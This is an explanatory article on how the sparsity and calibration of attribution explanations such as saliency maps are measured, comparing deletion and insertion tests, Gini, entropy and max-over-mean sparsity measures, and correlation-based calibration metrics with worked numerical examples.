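# Sparsity and calibration of attribution explanations, and how to measure them

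## Attribution scores and what tests of their ranking leave out

An attribution explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for its importance to that output. The parts may be the pixels or regions of a photograph, or the words of a sentence. For an image, the scores can be shown as a heatmap, called a saliency map. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Ranking the features is enough to answer the first half, but the second half depends on the sizes of the scores. Two properties describe those sizes. Sparsity is how much of the total attribution falls on a few features. Calibration is how closely the ratio of two scores matches the ratio of the two features' effects on the output.

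In a linear model the second half has an exact answer. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the prediction is $115,000, of which the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000. These are attribution scores relative to a baseline of zero, a baseline being the value that stands for an absent feature. Their order means something and so does their ratio of 10.5 to 1. (The bare gradient would give 1.05 and 10, the opposite order, because it measures what one more dollar would add.)

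Deep networks rarely allow such a clean split, since their features interact, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for dividing up the credit. Many of these are post-hoc methods, which explain an already trained model from outside without changing it. Four of them come up again and again:

- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps in the last layer of a convolutional image network (grids that record where each learned pattern appears), weights each by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them into one coarse heatmap.
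- RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average class score over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient for each feature along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the distance the feature travelled.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features.

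The resulting scores are on different scales. A RISE score is an average class probability. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to fix a fault of plain gradients, which it illustrates with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. The gradient is zero where the function is flat, so the feature responsible for the whole rise receives an attribution of zero.

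The methods also rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Choosing a method therefore requires a test, and most tests aim to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making process.

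Human judgement is a poor guide to whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road, and a person who expects to see the car highlighted will rate the map lower. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use this example in *RISE* to argue for tests that measure the model's response rather than human judgement.

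### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests became the standard reference point for later work on saliency maps. Both assume that if a region caused the decision, removing it should undo the decision.

1. Sort the regions of the saliency map from the highest attribution score to the lowest. A map of 7 × 7 cells over an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 regions, each 32 pixels square.
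2. Mask the top region by setting its pixels to a constant, for example black.
3. Run the model on the damaged image and record the score of the class it predicted for the intact one.
4. Mask the next region as well, record the class score again, and carry on until nothing of the image is left.
5. Divide the recorded scores by their maximum, plot them against the proportion of the image masked, and take the area under the curve.

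The area under the deletion curve is called the deletion AUC, or DAUC. A low value is good because it means the class score collapsed early, while the highest-ranked regions were being removed. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the regions to full sharpness in the same order. It yields the insertion AUC, or IAUC, for which a high value is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately treated absent regions differently in the two tests. Insertion starts from a blurred image because a classifier might classify an oval patch on a blank canvas as a balloon, and blurring leaves fewer such sharp edges. Deletion uses constant values because blurring a small region does little, since a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. Both choices still show the model images unlike those it was trained on, which is a weakness of every test of this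 kind.

Damaging an image in heatmap order was already a three-year-old idea. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random values on 5,040 ImageNet photographs. They followed each heatmap's order for the first 100 blocks (15.7% of the image) and compared the results with those of a random order. All these versions use the saliency map only to order the regions, and the rest of the measurement comes from the model.

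### The same order with different scores

The procedure uses the sizes of the scores only to sort the regions, so any change to a map that preserves the order of its regions leaves both areas the same.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrated this with a single map. They used Score-CAM to explain how ResNet50, a convolutional network, classified a photograph from the bird dataset CUB-200-2011. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each feature map by how the class score responds when only the image areas that activate it stay visible. They multiplied every score in the map by a coefficient and applied a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the sum of the results, then repeated this with larger coefficients. The maps look increasingly focused, yet all four versions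 have the same DAUC and the same IAUC.

After the softmax, the ratio of two scores *a* and *b* becomes *e*^(k(a−b)), where *k* is the coefficient. If *a* was larger than *b*, this ratio is above 1 for every positive *k*, so the order stays the same, but the ratio grows without limit as *k* increases.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an input has four regions, and masking region A removes 50% of the model's class score, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%, regardless of the order of masking. One attribution map has scores in these proportions, and applying a softmax to it produces two others.

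| Region | Share of class score lost when masked | Original map | After softmax, coefficient 1 | After softmax, coefficient 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| B | 30% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| C | 15% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| D | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Deletion AUC | | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Insertion AUC | | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The middle map suggests that the model used the whole picture almost evenly, and the last suggests that it used little besides region A. Only the original map has the proportions right, but the two areas do not distinguish it from the others. They do still reveal a wrong order, since masking D first and A last would raise the deletion area to 0.69.

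One photograph is enough evidence here because the result follows from the procedure and would hold for any model and any method. The two areas are still useful, because two methods that order the regions differently can get different areas, and the difference gives information about which method found the regions the model depends on. But the areas cannot show how much more one region mattered than another, although a heatmap with a colour scale appears to show this.

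Gomez and colleagues proposed reporting two more properties alongside the areas. The first is sparsity, or how narrowly the map is focused, which they measure by comparing its highest score with its mean. The second is calibration. In a perfectly calibrated map, a region with twice the score of another has twice the effect on the class score. To test calibration, they use the same masking or unblurring as Petsiuk and colleagues, but they correlate the map's scores with the successive changes in the class score instead of computing an area.

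They were tentative about whether either property matters. They suggested that a focused map might be easier for people to understand and that calibration "could be a useful property", but left both ideas to be tested in future user experiments.

Sparsity can be computed from the map alone, but calibration also depends on the model. In the invented example, the last map is the sparsest of the three but is less well calibrated, because its ratio of A to B is about 7.4 while the ratio of the effects is 1.7. If a model does depend on one small region, though, a calibrated map will also be sparse.

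### Earlier measurements of both properties

Sparsity and calibration had both been studied before Gomez and colleagues called them "two previously unstudied properties", though the names and the particular formulas were theirs.

Researchers had studied sparsity for some years. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) listed two desirable characteristics of an attribution explanation, sparseness and stability under small changes of the input. They measured sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and illustrated the difference with two models' saliency maps of the same bird photograph. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) measured the opposite property, which they called complexity and defined as the entropy of the features'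 shares of the total absolute attribution. An explanation that rests on one feature scores zero, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores the maximum. They argued that people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation that draws on every feature may be faithful and still too difficult to follow.

Earlier papers had also compared the sizes of scores with the sizes of effects. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed features, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the scores, for SHAP and other methods. A year earlier, Ancona and colleagues had drawn a hundred random groups of features from each input, removed each group, and computed the Pearson correlation between the group's summed scores and the change in output, averaged over a thousand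 inputs per dataset. In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues defined faithfulness by much the same calculation and explicitly required the change in output to be proportional to the summed scores.

The claim of novelty fails even if it was meant only for saliency maps of image classifiers. Ancona and colleagues ran their correlation on Inception V3, a large image network, with ImageNet photographs, and Chalasani and colleagues also worked with image classifiers. Only the definition of calibration as a match of ratios and the use of the map's own masking order to compute the correlation are new. The earlier work used random groups of features.

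The older papers mostly classed this kind of correlation as a measure of faithfulness. In *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (2023), Gomez and Mouchère, two of the three people who had named it calibration a year earlier, also list their two correlations among the faithfulness metrics, with the deletion and insertion areas. This is defensible, because a map with the right order but the wrong proportions does misdescribe the model. But using "faithfulness" for both order and proportions makes it easy to report a good deletion area and let readers assume that the proportions are right too.

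### Similar names for other things

Sparse attributions are not the same as a sparse model, meaning one in which most of the weights are zero. For a network with a single layer the two go together: Chalasani and colleagues prove that sparse weights there give sparse Integrated Gradients scores. In deeper networks the link is loose. When they trained convolutional networks with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, the attributions became far less concentrated than adversarial training made them at comparable accuracy. (Adversarial training feeds the model inputs altered so as to mislead it.)

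In most of machine learning, calibration refers to predictions. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) gives the condition as E(*Y* | *P*) = *P*, where *Y* is a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0 and *P* is the classifier's confidence that the label is 1. Among all the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 80%, the label should be 1 in 80%. Gomez and colleagues took the word from this literature and applied it to the explanation's scores instead of the model's confidence. Neither property implies the other. Their softmax demonstration left the classifier unchanged, so its confidence was equally well calibrated for the most diffuse map and the most focused one.

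The Calibrated Explanations method attaches uncertainty intervals to explanations. Each interval indicates how uncertain a feature's score is. Two scores can both have narrow intervals even when the ratio between them doesn't match the ratio between their features' effects.

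## Ways to measure how concentrated the scores are

In the four-region example, the softmax with a coefficient of 10 produced a clearly more concentrated map. Real maps are rarely so easy to compare, and researchers have used at least six formulas to measure sparsity. These formulas weight a map's peak, middle range and empty regions differently, so two of them can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

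Different measures of concentration can rank the same maps differently. For example, suppose two hypothetical maps each have four regions, with scores of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) in map P and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in map Q. P has the higher peak, but Q has more regions with no attribution.

### Formulas that need only the map

Gomez and colleagues divide the highest score in a map by the mean score. Attribution methods produce scores in very different ranges, so they first apply min-max normalisation, which shifts and stretches the map until its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1:

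S′ = (S − min S) / (max S − min S)

Sparsity = max S′ / mean S′ = 1 / mean S′

Since the highest score is now 1, the measure is one divided by the mean. Map P becomes (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0), with a mean of 0.417 and a sparsity of 2.4. Map Q becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), with a sparsity of 2.0. A sparsity of 2 means that the mean score is half the highest score, and a sparsity of 16 means that it is one sixteenth. For a map of N regions, the measure ranges from N/(N − 1), when all regions but one share the top score, to N, when all regions but one share the bottom score.

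The Gini index, which Chalasani and colleagues applied to attributions, takes every score into account. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, sort the scores from smallest to largest, call the *k*-th of them c(k), and define

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ [c(k) / total] × [(N − k + ½) / N]

where the sum runs over all N features. Each feature's share of the total gets a weight, and the smallest scores get the largest weights. With four regions the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. For map P the weighted shares add up to 0.275, which gives a Gini index of 0.45. For map Q they add up to 0.25, which gives 0.50.

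The Gini index can also be read from a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of features counted so far, from lowest score to highest, and the vertical axis is their share of the total score. If all scores are equal, the graph is a straight line at 45 degrees and the index is 0. Otherwise the curve falls below that line, and the index is twice the area between the two. When one of the N features has the entire score, the index is 1 − 1/N.

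Bhatt and colleagues convert the scores into shares of the total absolute attribution, p, and take their entropy:

Complexity = − Σ p ln p

A lower value means a sparser map, and an even spread gives the maximum, ln N. Map P has an entropy of 0.95 and map Q has 0.69. Raising *e* to these numbers makes them easier to interpret. P is as complex as an even split among 2.6 features, and Q is as complex as an even split among exactly 2. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of such formulas, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) call this definition computationally convenient but warn that it may not match how people think of complexity.

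A simpler measure is the fraction of features whose share of the total absolute score exceeds a threshold. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of thirteen attribution methods on models that read scanned documents, reports this fraction alongside the Gini index and entropy. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, map P has three of its four regions above the threshold and Q has two, so Q is sparser. At 0.25, P has one and Q still has two, so P is sparser. The measure can also fail when there are many features. In a perfectly even map of 196 patches, each patch holds about 0.5% of the total, so a threshold of 1% leaves no patch above it, and the least sparse map possible gets the best possible result.

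Poppi and colleagues use the L1 norm of the map, which is the sum of its absolute scores. This measures concentration only after the map is normalised. The raw scores of P and Q, for example, both add up to 1. If a method satisfies completeness and gives no negative scores, the sum is the same however it divides the credit among the features. If the map is normalised to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm is N times the mean, so dividing N by the norm gives the sparsity of Gomez and colleagues. The two measures therefore always rank maps of the same size in the same order of concentration.

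| Measure | Sparser means | Possible values | Map P | Map Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over mean, after min-max | higher | N/(N − 1) to N | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Gini index | higher | 0 to 1 − 1/N | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | 0 to ln N | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Share of features above 0.1 | lower | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Share of features above 0.25 | lower | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| L1 norm of raw scores | lower | 0 upwards | 1 | 1 |

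Maximum over mean thus reverses the order given by the Gini index and entropy.

### Effective complexity, which also needs the model

Nguyen and Martínez proposed effective complexity, a measure that depends on the model's output. As Subhash and colleagues restate it, effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the expected change in the output below a chosen tolerance when the other features vary. A low value means that fixing a few features is enough to keep the prediction roughly stable.

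Letting features vary over all their plausible values takes a lot of computation, so Saifullah and colleagues replace features with baseline values instead. They start with those that have the lowest absolute scores and stop when the squared relative change in the output passes a threshold. The result is the fraction of features left.

In the four-region example, masking D lowers the class score by 5%, masking C and D lowers it by 20%, and masking B, C and D lowers it by 50%. If the tolerance is a loss of 25%, A and B must stay unmasked, so the effective complexity is 2. The original map and both softmax versions all get this value, because the procedure uses the scores only to sort the regions. Like the deletion and insertion areas, effective complexity therefore doesn't measure how concentrated the scores are. An explanation could give four regions almost identical scores and still reach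 the minimum of 1, provided the model depended on only one region and that region scored slightly higher than the others.

A wrong order, however, makes the value worse. If a map ranked D first and A last, masking A alone would halve the class score, so all four regions would have to stay. The measure depends on how few features the model needs and how well the explanation ranks them, not on how concentrated the scores are. As Subhash and colleagues describe it, effective complexity includes or excludes a feature, while entropy weighs its magnitude. Saifullah and colleagues found at most a very weak correlation between effective complexity and the measures that use the map alone.

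### Six properties of a good measure

Hurley and Rickard tried to determine which formula should count as a sparsity measure. They compared fifteen measures used in signal processing, where a sparse signal has most of its energy in a few coefficients. They started from the economics of inequality, treating coefficients as people and energy as wealth. Four of their six criteria go back to the economist Hugh Dalton.

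- Robin Hood: moving some of a larger score to a smaller one, without making the smaller one overtake it, lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every score lowers sparsity, unless all the scores were equal to begin with.
- Cloning: combining a map with an exact copy of itself leaves sparsity unchanged.
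- Bill Gates: once one score is large enough, increasing it further raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding a feature with a score of zero raises sparsity.

The last two properties need no separate test if a measure has the others. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies as well. The scores (3, 1) illustrate the second proof. Three copies of them are as sparse as one, by Cloning. Emptying one copy and dividing its contents between the other two in proportion gives (4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). This is Robin Hood in reverse, so it raises sparsity. Multiplying by two thirds doesn't change the sparsity, by Scaling, and gives (3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0), which is two copies of (3, 1, 0). By Cloning again, (3, 1, 0) is therefore sparser than (3, 1).

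Applying all six changes to one set of scores, (0, 1, 3, 5), shows how three of the measures respond:

| Change | New scores | Sparsity should | Gini index | Entropy complexity | Maximum over mean, after min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 3, 5 | | 0.47 | 0.94 | 2.22 |
| Robin Hood | 0, 2, 3, 4 | fall | 0.36 | 1.06 | 1.78 |
| Scaling | 0, 2, 6, 10 | stay the same | 0.47 | 0.94 | 2.22 |
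| Rising Tide | 1, 2, 4, 6 | fall | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.22 |
| Cloning | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | stay the same | 0.47 | 1.63 | 2.22 |
| Bill Gates | 0, 1, 3, 20 | rise | 0.65 | 0.54 | 3.33 |
| Babies | 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | rise | 0.58 | 0.94 | 2.78 |

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard prove that the Gini index meets all six criteria. It is the only one of their fifteen measures that does. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares, comes next and fails only Cloning. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) describes a family of other measures that also meet all six criteria.

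The fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard tested do not include entropy as Bhatt and colleagues define it, which is computed on each score's share of the total. They did test two Shannon entropies, which fail all six criteria, but one uses squared scores and the other does not divide by the total, so those results do not apply to the entropy of the shares. That entropy passes four criteria and fails two, because cloning a map adds ln 2 (0.69) to it and adding a zero does not change it. Subtracting the entropy from its maximum, ln N, fixes both failures and gives what economists call the Theil index. Cloning then raises both terms by the same amount, and an extra zero raises only ln N.

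The next table gives the results for each measure that needs only the map. The rows for the Gini index and the L1 norm come from Hurley and Rickard, and the others follow from the formulas with simple arithmetic.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropy complexity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
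| Entropy divided by ln N | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Maximum over mean, no normalisation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum over mean, after min-max | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Share of features above a threshold | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| L1 norm of raw scores | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The six criteria do not settle every comparison. The two lowest regions hold 20% of the total in map P and 0% in map Q, while the three lowest hold 40% in P and 50% in Q. The two curves behind the Gini index therefore cross, and no series of Robin Hood transfers can turn either map into the other. Measures that score a map as less sparse after every such transfer can still disagree about P and Q. For example, the sum of the fourth powers of the shares is 0.133 for P and 0.125 for Q, which makes P sparser, as maximum over mean does. So the reversal in the first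 table reflects a choice about whether a high peak or a large empty area matters more, and does not prove maximum over mean wrong. Someone has to make that choice on other grounds, such as what readers of the map need.

### Where maximum over mean goes wrong

Neither Gomez and colleagues nor Hurley and Rickard tested the ratio on the six criteria, but a few other pairs of maps are enough to show its faults.

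The ratio depends on the highest score, the mean and (through normalisation) the lowest score, so transfers among the scores in between don't change it. Moving attribution from one of these scores to an empty region also leaves it unchanged, as long as another region stays at zero. For example, moving half of the second score in (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) to the third region gives map P. One more region carries attribution, the Gini index falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and entropy rises from 0.67 to 0.95, but maximum over mean stays at 2.4.

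Min-max normalisation also causes problems because it subtracts the lowest score, which removes any constant that all the regions share. A large shared constant is what makes a map diffuse. In the softmax example, a coefficient of 1 spread the attribution almost evenly, and the Gini index drops from 0.38 to 0.09. But maximum over mean rises slightly, from 2.25 to 2.37, so by this measure the flattened map is sparser. Without normalisation, the ratio would have fallen from 2.00 to 1.27.

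Near-uniform maps produce the most erratic results. The scores (1, 1, 1, 1.001) become (0, 0, 0, 1) and get a sparsity of 4, the highest possible for a map of four regions. The scores (1, 1, 1, 0.999) become (1, 1, 1, 0) and get 1.33, the lowest possible. If all four scores are exactly 1, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. Anyone who averages this measure over a dataset should check for near-uniform maps, since a little noise can push their sparsity to either extreme.

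The ratio fails the Bill Gates and Babies criteria for the same reason. Raising the largest score in (1, 1, 1, 2) to 100 should increase sparsity, but the ratio is already at its maximum of 4. Adding a region with a score of zero to (1, 1, 1, 2) should also increase sparsity, but it halves the ratio to 2. Normalisation sets the lowest score to 0, so the three regions that score 1 become 0 in the original map but 0.5 once the map contains a true zero.

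Leaving out normalisation would restore three of the four missing properties, all except Robin Hood. When the lowest score in a map is already 0, as in P and Q, normalisation only divides the scores by the maximum, which doesn't change the ratio.

There is a case for subtracting the lowest score with some methods, such as RISE. RISE scores are average class probabilities, so even a pixel that the model ignores gets a positive score. Subtracting the lowest score removes roughly that background, and it also matches what a reader sees if the software stretches the colour scale from the lowest score to the highest. With Integrated Gradients, however, a score of zero means that a feature contributed nothing, and subtracting the lowest score moves that zero point. Whether the Rising Tide criterion should apply therefore depends on whether a zero score has a meaning in the method being measured,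 so no single normalisation rule suits all methods.

### Signed scores

Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the output, and all the measures above need a rule for handling these scores. Bhatt and colleagues take absolute values, as do Saifullah and colleagues for the Gini index, and Hurley and Rickard assume throughout that only magnitudes matter. A feature that strongly lowers the output then counts as much as one that strongly raises it.

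Min-max normalisation of signed scores can make an influential region look irrelevant and irrelevant regions look important. Suppose a map's scores are (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.2), so the first region has the largest effect and the middle two have none. Normalisation turns these into (0, 0.75, 0.75, 1), with a sparsity (maximum over mean) of 1.6. Taking absolute values first gives (1, 0, 0, 0.33) and a sparsity of 3.0. When a method produces negative scores, a paper that reports maximum over mean without stating how it handled signs omits a choice that can nearly double the result.

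Signs also matter when someone averages several explanations. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations of the same prediction, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each attributes the prediction to a single feature and has an entropy of 0, the minimum. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features. Bhatt and colleagues designed their procedures for combining explanations to prevent this increase in complexity.

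### Number of features and resolution

Saliency maps of the same photograph can have different numbers of regions, and this changes the highest value that each measure can take. The ceiling of maximum over mean is the number of regions, which is 49 for a 7 × 7 map, 196 for a 14 × 14 map and 50,176 for a map with a score for every pixel of a 224 × 224 image. A method that works on a coarse grid therefore cannot reach some values that a method with a finer grid can. The ceiling of the Gini index changes much less, from 0.980 to 0.995 to almost exactly 1. The maximum entropy rises from 3.9 to 5.3 to 10.8.

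Enlarging a map, unlike computing a finer one, adds no information. If software enlarges a 7 × 7 map to 14 × 14 by repeating each score in a block of four, it clones the scores. The Gini index and maximum over mean stay the same, but entropy rises by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Saifullah and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum, ln N, to compare documents with different numbers of features. All values lie between 0 and 1, and an even map scores 1 at any size. But the result for uneven maps still depends on resolution. Map Q has an entropy of 0.69 out of a maximum of 1.39, or 0.50. Repeating each score four times raises this to 2.08 out of 2.77, or 0.75. Subtracting the entropy from its maximum instead gives 0.69 in both cases.

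Hurley and Rickard also tested this with an experiment. They drew larger and larger sets of numbers from a single Poisson distribution and measured the sparsity of each set, expecting a good measure to settle on one value as the sets grew. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis (a statistic for how peaked a distribution is) did so. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is a debatable requirement for some applications. If all the maps being compared have the same number of regions, Cloning doesn't matter, and the Hoyer measure is then as good as the Gini index by their criteria.

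None of these measures considers where the regions are, and Hurley and Rickard explicitly require that rearranging the scores not change the result. A map with five bright regions clumped on a bird's head is therefore as sparse as one with the same five scattered across the photograph, though few readers would call the second map focused. Measuring compactness requires a different formula. For models that label each word of a document, Saifullah and colleagues set negative scores to zero, scale the rest to sum to 1, and compute the root mean square distance of all words from the word being labelled, weighted by their attributions. The result is small when the attribution lies close to that word, even if it is spread over many neighbours.

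### Pixels or groups of features

Sparsity also depends on what counts as one feature. A document model may read 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by 768 numbers, together with a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Scoring each number separately gives more than half a million scores. Saifullah and colleagues combine these scores by whole word and image patch before measuring sparsity. This reduces computation, and people understand whole words better than fragments. It also makes comparisons between methods fairer. Methods that mask parts of the input already score groups of features, so their explanations are coarser and look simpler than those of gradient methods, which score every number. Unless both use the same groups, a comparison of their sparsity partly measures the difference in group size.

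Saifullah and colleagues add up the scores in each group, multiply the sum by the size of the smallest group, and divide it by the size of the group being scored. This keeps large groups from looking important merely because they contain more scores. If the smallest group has one token, for example, a word made of three tokens gets a third of its summed score. The correction is reasonable for comparing words with patches, but the corrected scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output, so Saifullah and colleagues test completeness on the raw scores.

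Adding the scores in a group before taking absolute values lets positive and negative scores cancel. For example, two groups of two pixels might have scores (0.5, −0.5) and (0.1, 0.1). Adding first gives group scores of 0 and 0.2, so the second group holds all the attribution and the Gini index is 0.50. Taking absolute values first gives 1.0 and 0.2, so the first group holds five sixths of the attribution and the Gini index is 0.33.

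Saifullah and colleagues found such cancelling on a scanned budget document. Integrated Gradients gave certain words, such as the document's identity number, strongly positive scores for their text and negative scores for their position on the page. For some words the two nearly cancelled in the combined map, so those words looked irrelevant. Adding the scores first is appropriate for finding a word's net effect on the output, but it hides some of the words the model used and makes the explanation look sparser than it is.

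## Ways to measure how well the scores are scaled

Published measures of calibration differ in how they determine each region's effect on the output and in how closely they require the scores to follow those effects.

### Four levels of agreement

Gomez and colleagues define scores as perfectly calibrated when the ratios between them equal the ratios between the corresponding effects. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), Walker, Simon and colleagues describe nearly the same condition, which they call "proportional sensitivity". It requires that a feature's attribution be directly proportional to the change the feature causes in the output.

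It is safer to define calibration as proportionality, where each score equals *c* times the region's effect, with the same positive *c* for the whole map, than to define it by ratios. A ratio is undefined when a region has no effect, and a map with every sign reversed would still pass the ratio test, since −4 divided by −2 equals 4 divided by 2.

Scores can also agree with effects more loosely or more strictly than this. Suppose masking four regions lowers the class score by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

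| Level | Condition | Changes to the scores that make no difference | Scores that reach this level but no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | a larger effect means a larger score | any that keep the order | 100, 10, 1, 0 |
| Linear relation | score = *a* + *c* × effect | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number | 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| Proportionality | score = *c* × effect | multiplying by a positive number | 8, 4, 2, 0 |
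| Equality | score = effect | none | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |

Calibration requires scores to be proportional to what they measure, not just linearly related to it. Kelvins and degrees Celsius differ in the same way. Something at 20 °C is not twice as hot as something at 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary.

The level an explanation should reach depends on how people use it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the same attribution scores can be read as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the top few features. Scores read as predictions in percentage points of class probability must equal the actual changes, while a ranking needs only the right order.

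Software can lower a map's level before displaying it. Min-max normalisation turns the perfectly calibrated scores of the earlier four-region example (0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05) into 1, 0.56, 0.22 and 0. Region A now appears 4.5 times as important as region C, although its effect is only 3.3 times as large, and region D appears to have no effect.

### Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation

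Gomez and colleagues measure calibration with two correlations. Deletion Correlation (DC) reuses the deletion test:

1. Run the test and keep the class score from each step.
2. Subtract each class score from the one before it, which gives the drop that each region caused.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the drops and the regions' attribution scores.

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line. Insertion Correlation (IC) applies the same correlation to the insertion test, using rises in class score instead of drops.

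Each region requires one run of the model, so a 7 × 7 map needs 49 runs plus one on the starting image, while a 56 × 56 map needs about 3,000. The documentation of PyPI's *Faithfulness metrics for saliency maps*, a software package for these measures, describes an option for maps finer than 14 × 14 that masks several regions before each new run, so each measured effect belongs to a group of regions.

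The formula for DC in the 2022 paper appears to contain an indexing error. It defines *c*ₖ as the class score after *k* regions are masked and the drop as *v*ₖ = *c*ₖ − *c*ₖ₊₁, which is the drop from masking region *k* + 1. It then pairs this drop with the attribution score of region *k*. Read literally, the formula also omits the drop from masking the first region. The formula for IC has the same problem.

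If four regions have effects of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 regardless of masking order, a perfectly calibrated map has a DC of 1, but the literal formula gives 0.50. Gomez and colleagues describe the aim as correlating the scores with "their corresponding impact", so they probably did not intend the literal reading. The formula would be correct if *c*ₖ were the class score just before region *k* was masked, which is how a program that counts from zero would naturally store it. Anyone who writes their own version should check the pairing on a case with a known answer.

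### Why a correlation of 1 does not prove calibration

Even with the right pairing, DC and IC test for a linear relation, which is a weaker condition than calibration. The scores 5, 3, 2 and 1 in the table equal ten times the effects plus 1, so their correlation with the effects is 1. But the first region's score is 1.7 times the second's, while its effect is twice as large, and the last region has a positive score but no effect.

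The correlation can also be high when the relation is far from linear. Suppose the scores are 100, 10, 1 and 0. According to these scores, the first region is ten times as important as the second and a hundred times as important as the third, but the true ratios are 2 and 4. The correlation between the scores and the effects is still 0.91, because the first region, which has both the largest score and the largest effect, accounts for most of it.

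The opposite error occurs when all the effects are similar. If the effects are 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 and the scores are 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, no ratio between two scores is wrong by more than about 17%, and a reader would be right to conclude that the four regions matter about equally. Yet the correlation is −1. A low DC can therefore mean either that the scores are badly scaled or only that the effects hardly differ and the map gets the small differences wrong.

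Cosine similarity would fit the definition better than the Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from both sets of numbers before comparing them, so it doesn't detect a constant added to either set. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without this subtraction, and it is 1 only if the scores are proportional to the effects. It is 0.98 for the scores 5, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.998 for the four nearly equal regions. It is still 0.91 for 100, 10, 1 and 0, so scores with badly wrong ratios can also have a high cosine similarity, though below 1.

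### How the removal rule changes the effects

So far the effect of each region has been a fixed number. In a network whose features interact, the effect of removing a region depends on what else is missing. For example, if each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product *x*₁·*x*₂ is 1 only when both features are present, while the maximum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1 when at least one is present. The table gives the effects of *x*₁ and *x*₂, in that order.

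| Removal rule | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Mask one after the other, *x*₁ first (as in DC) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Restore one after the other, *x*₁ first (as in IC) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
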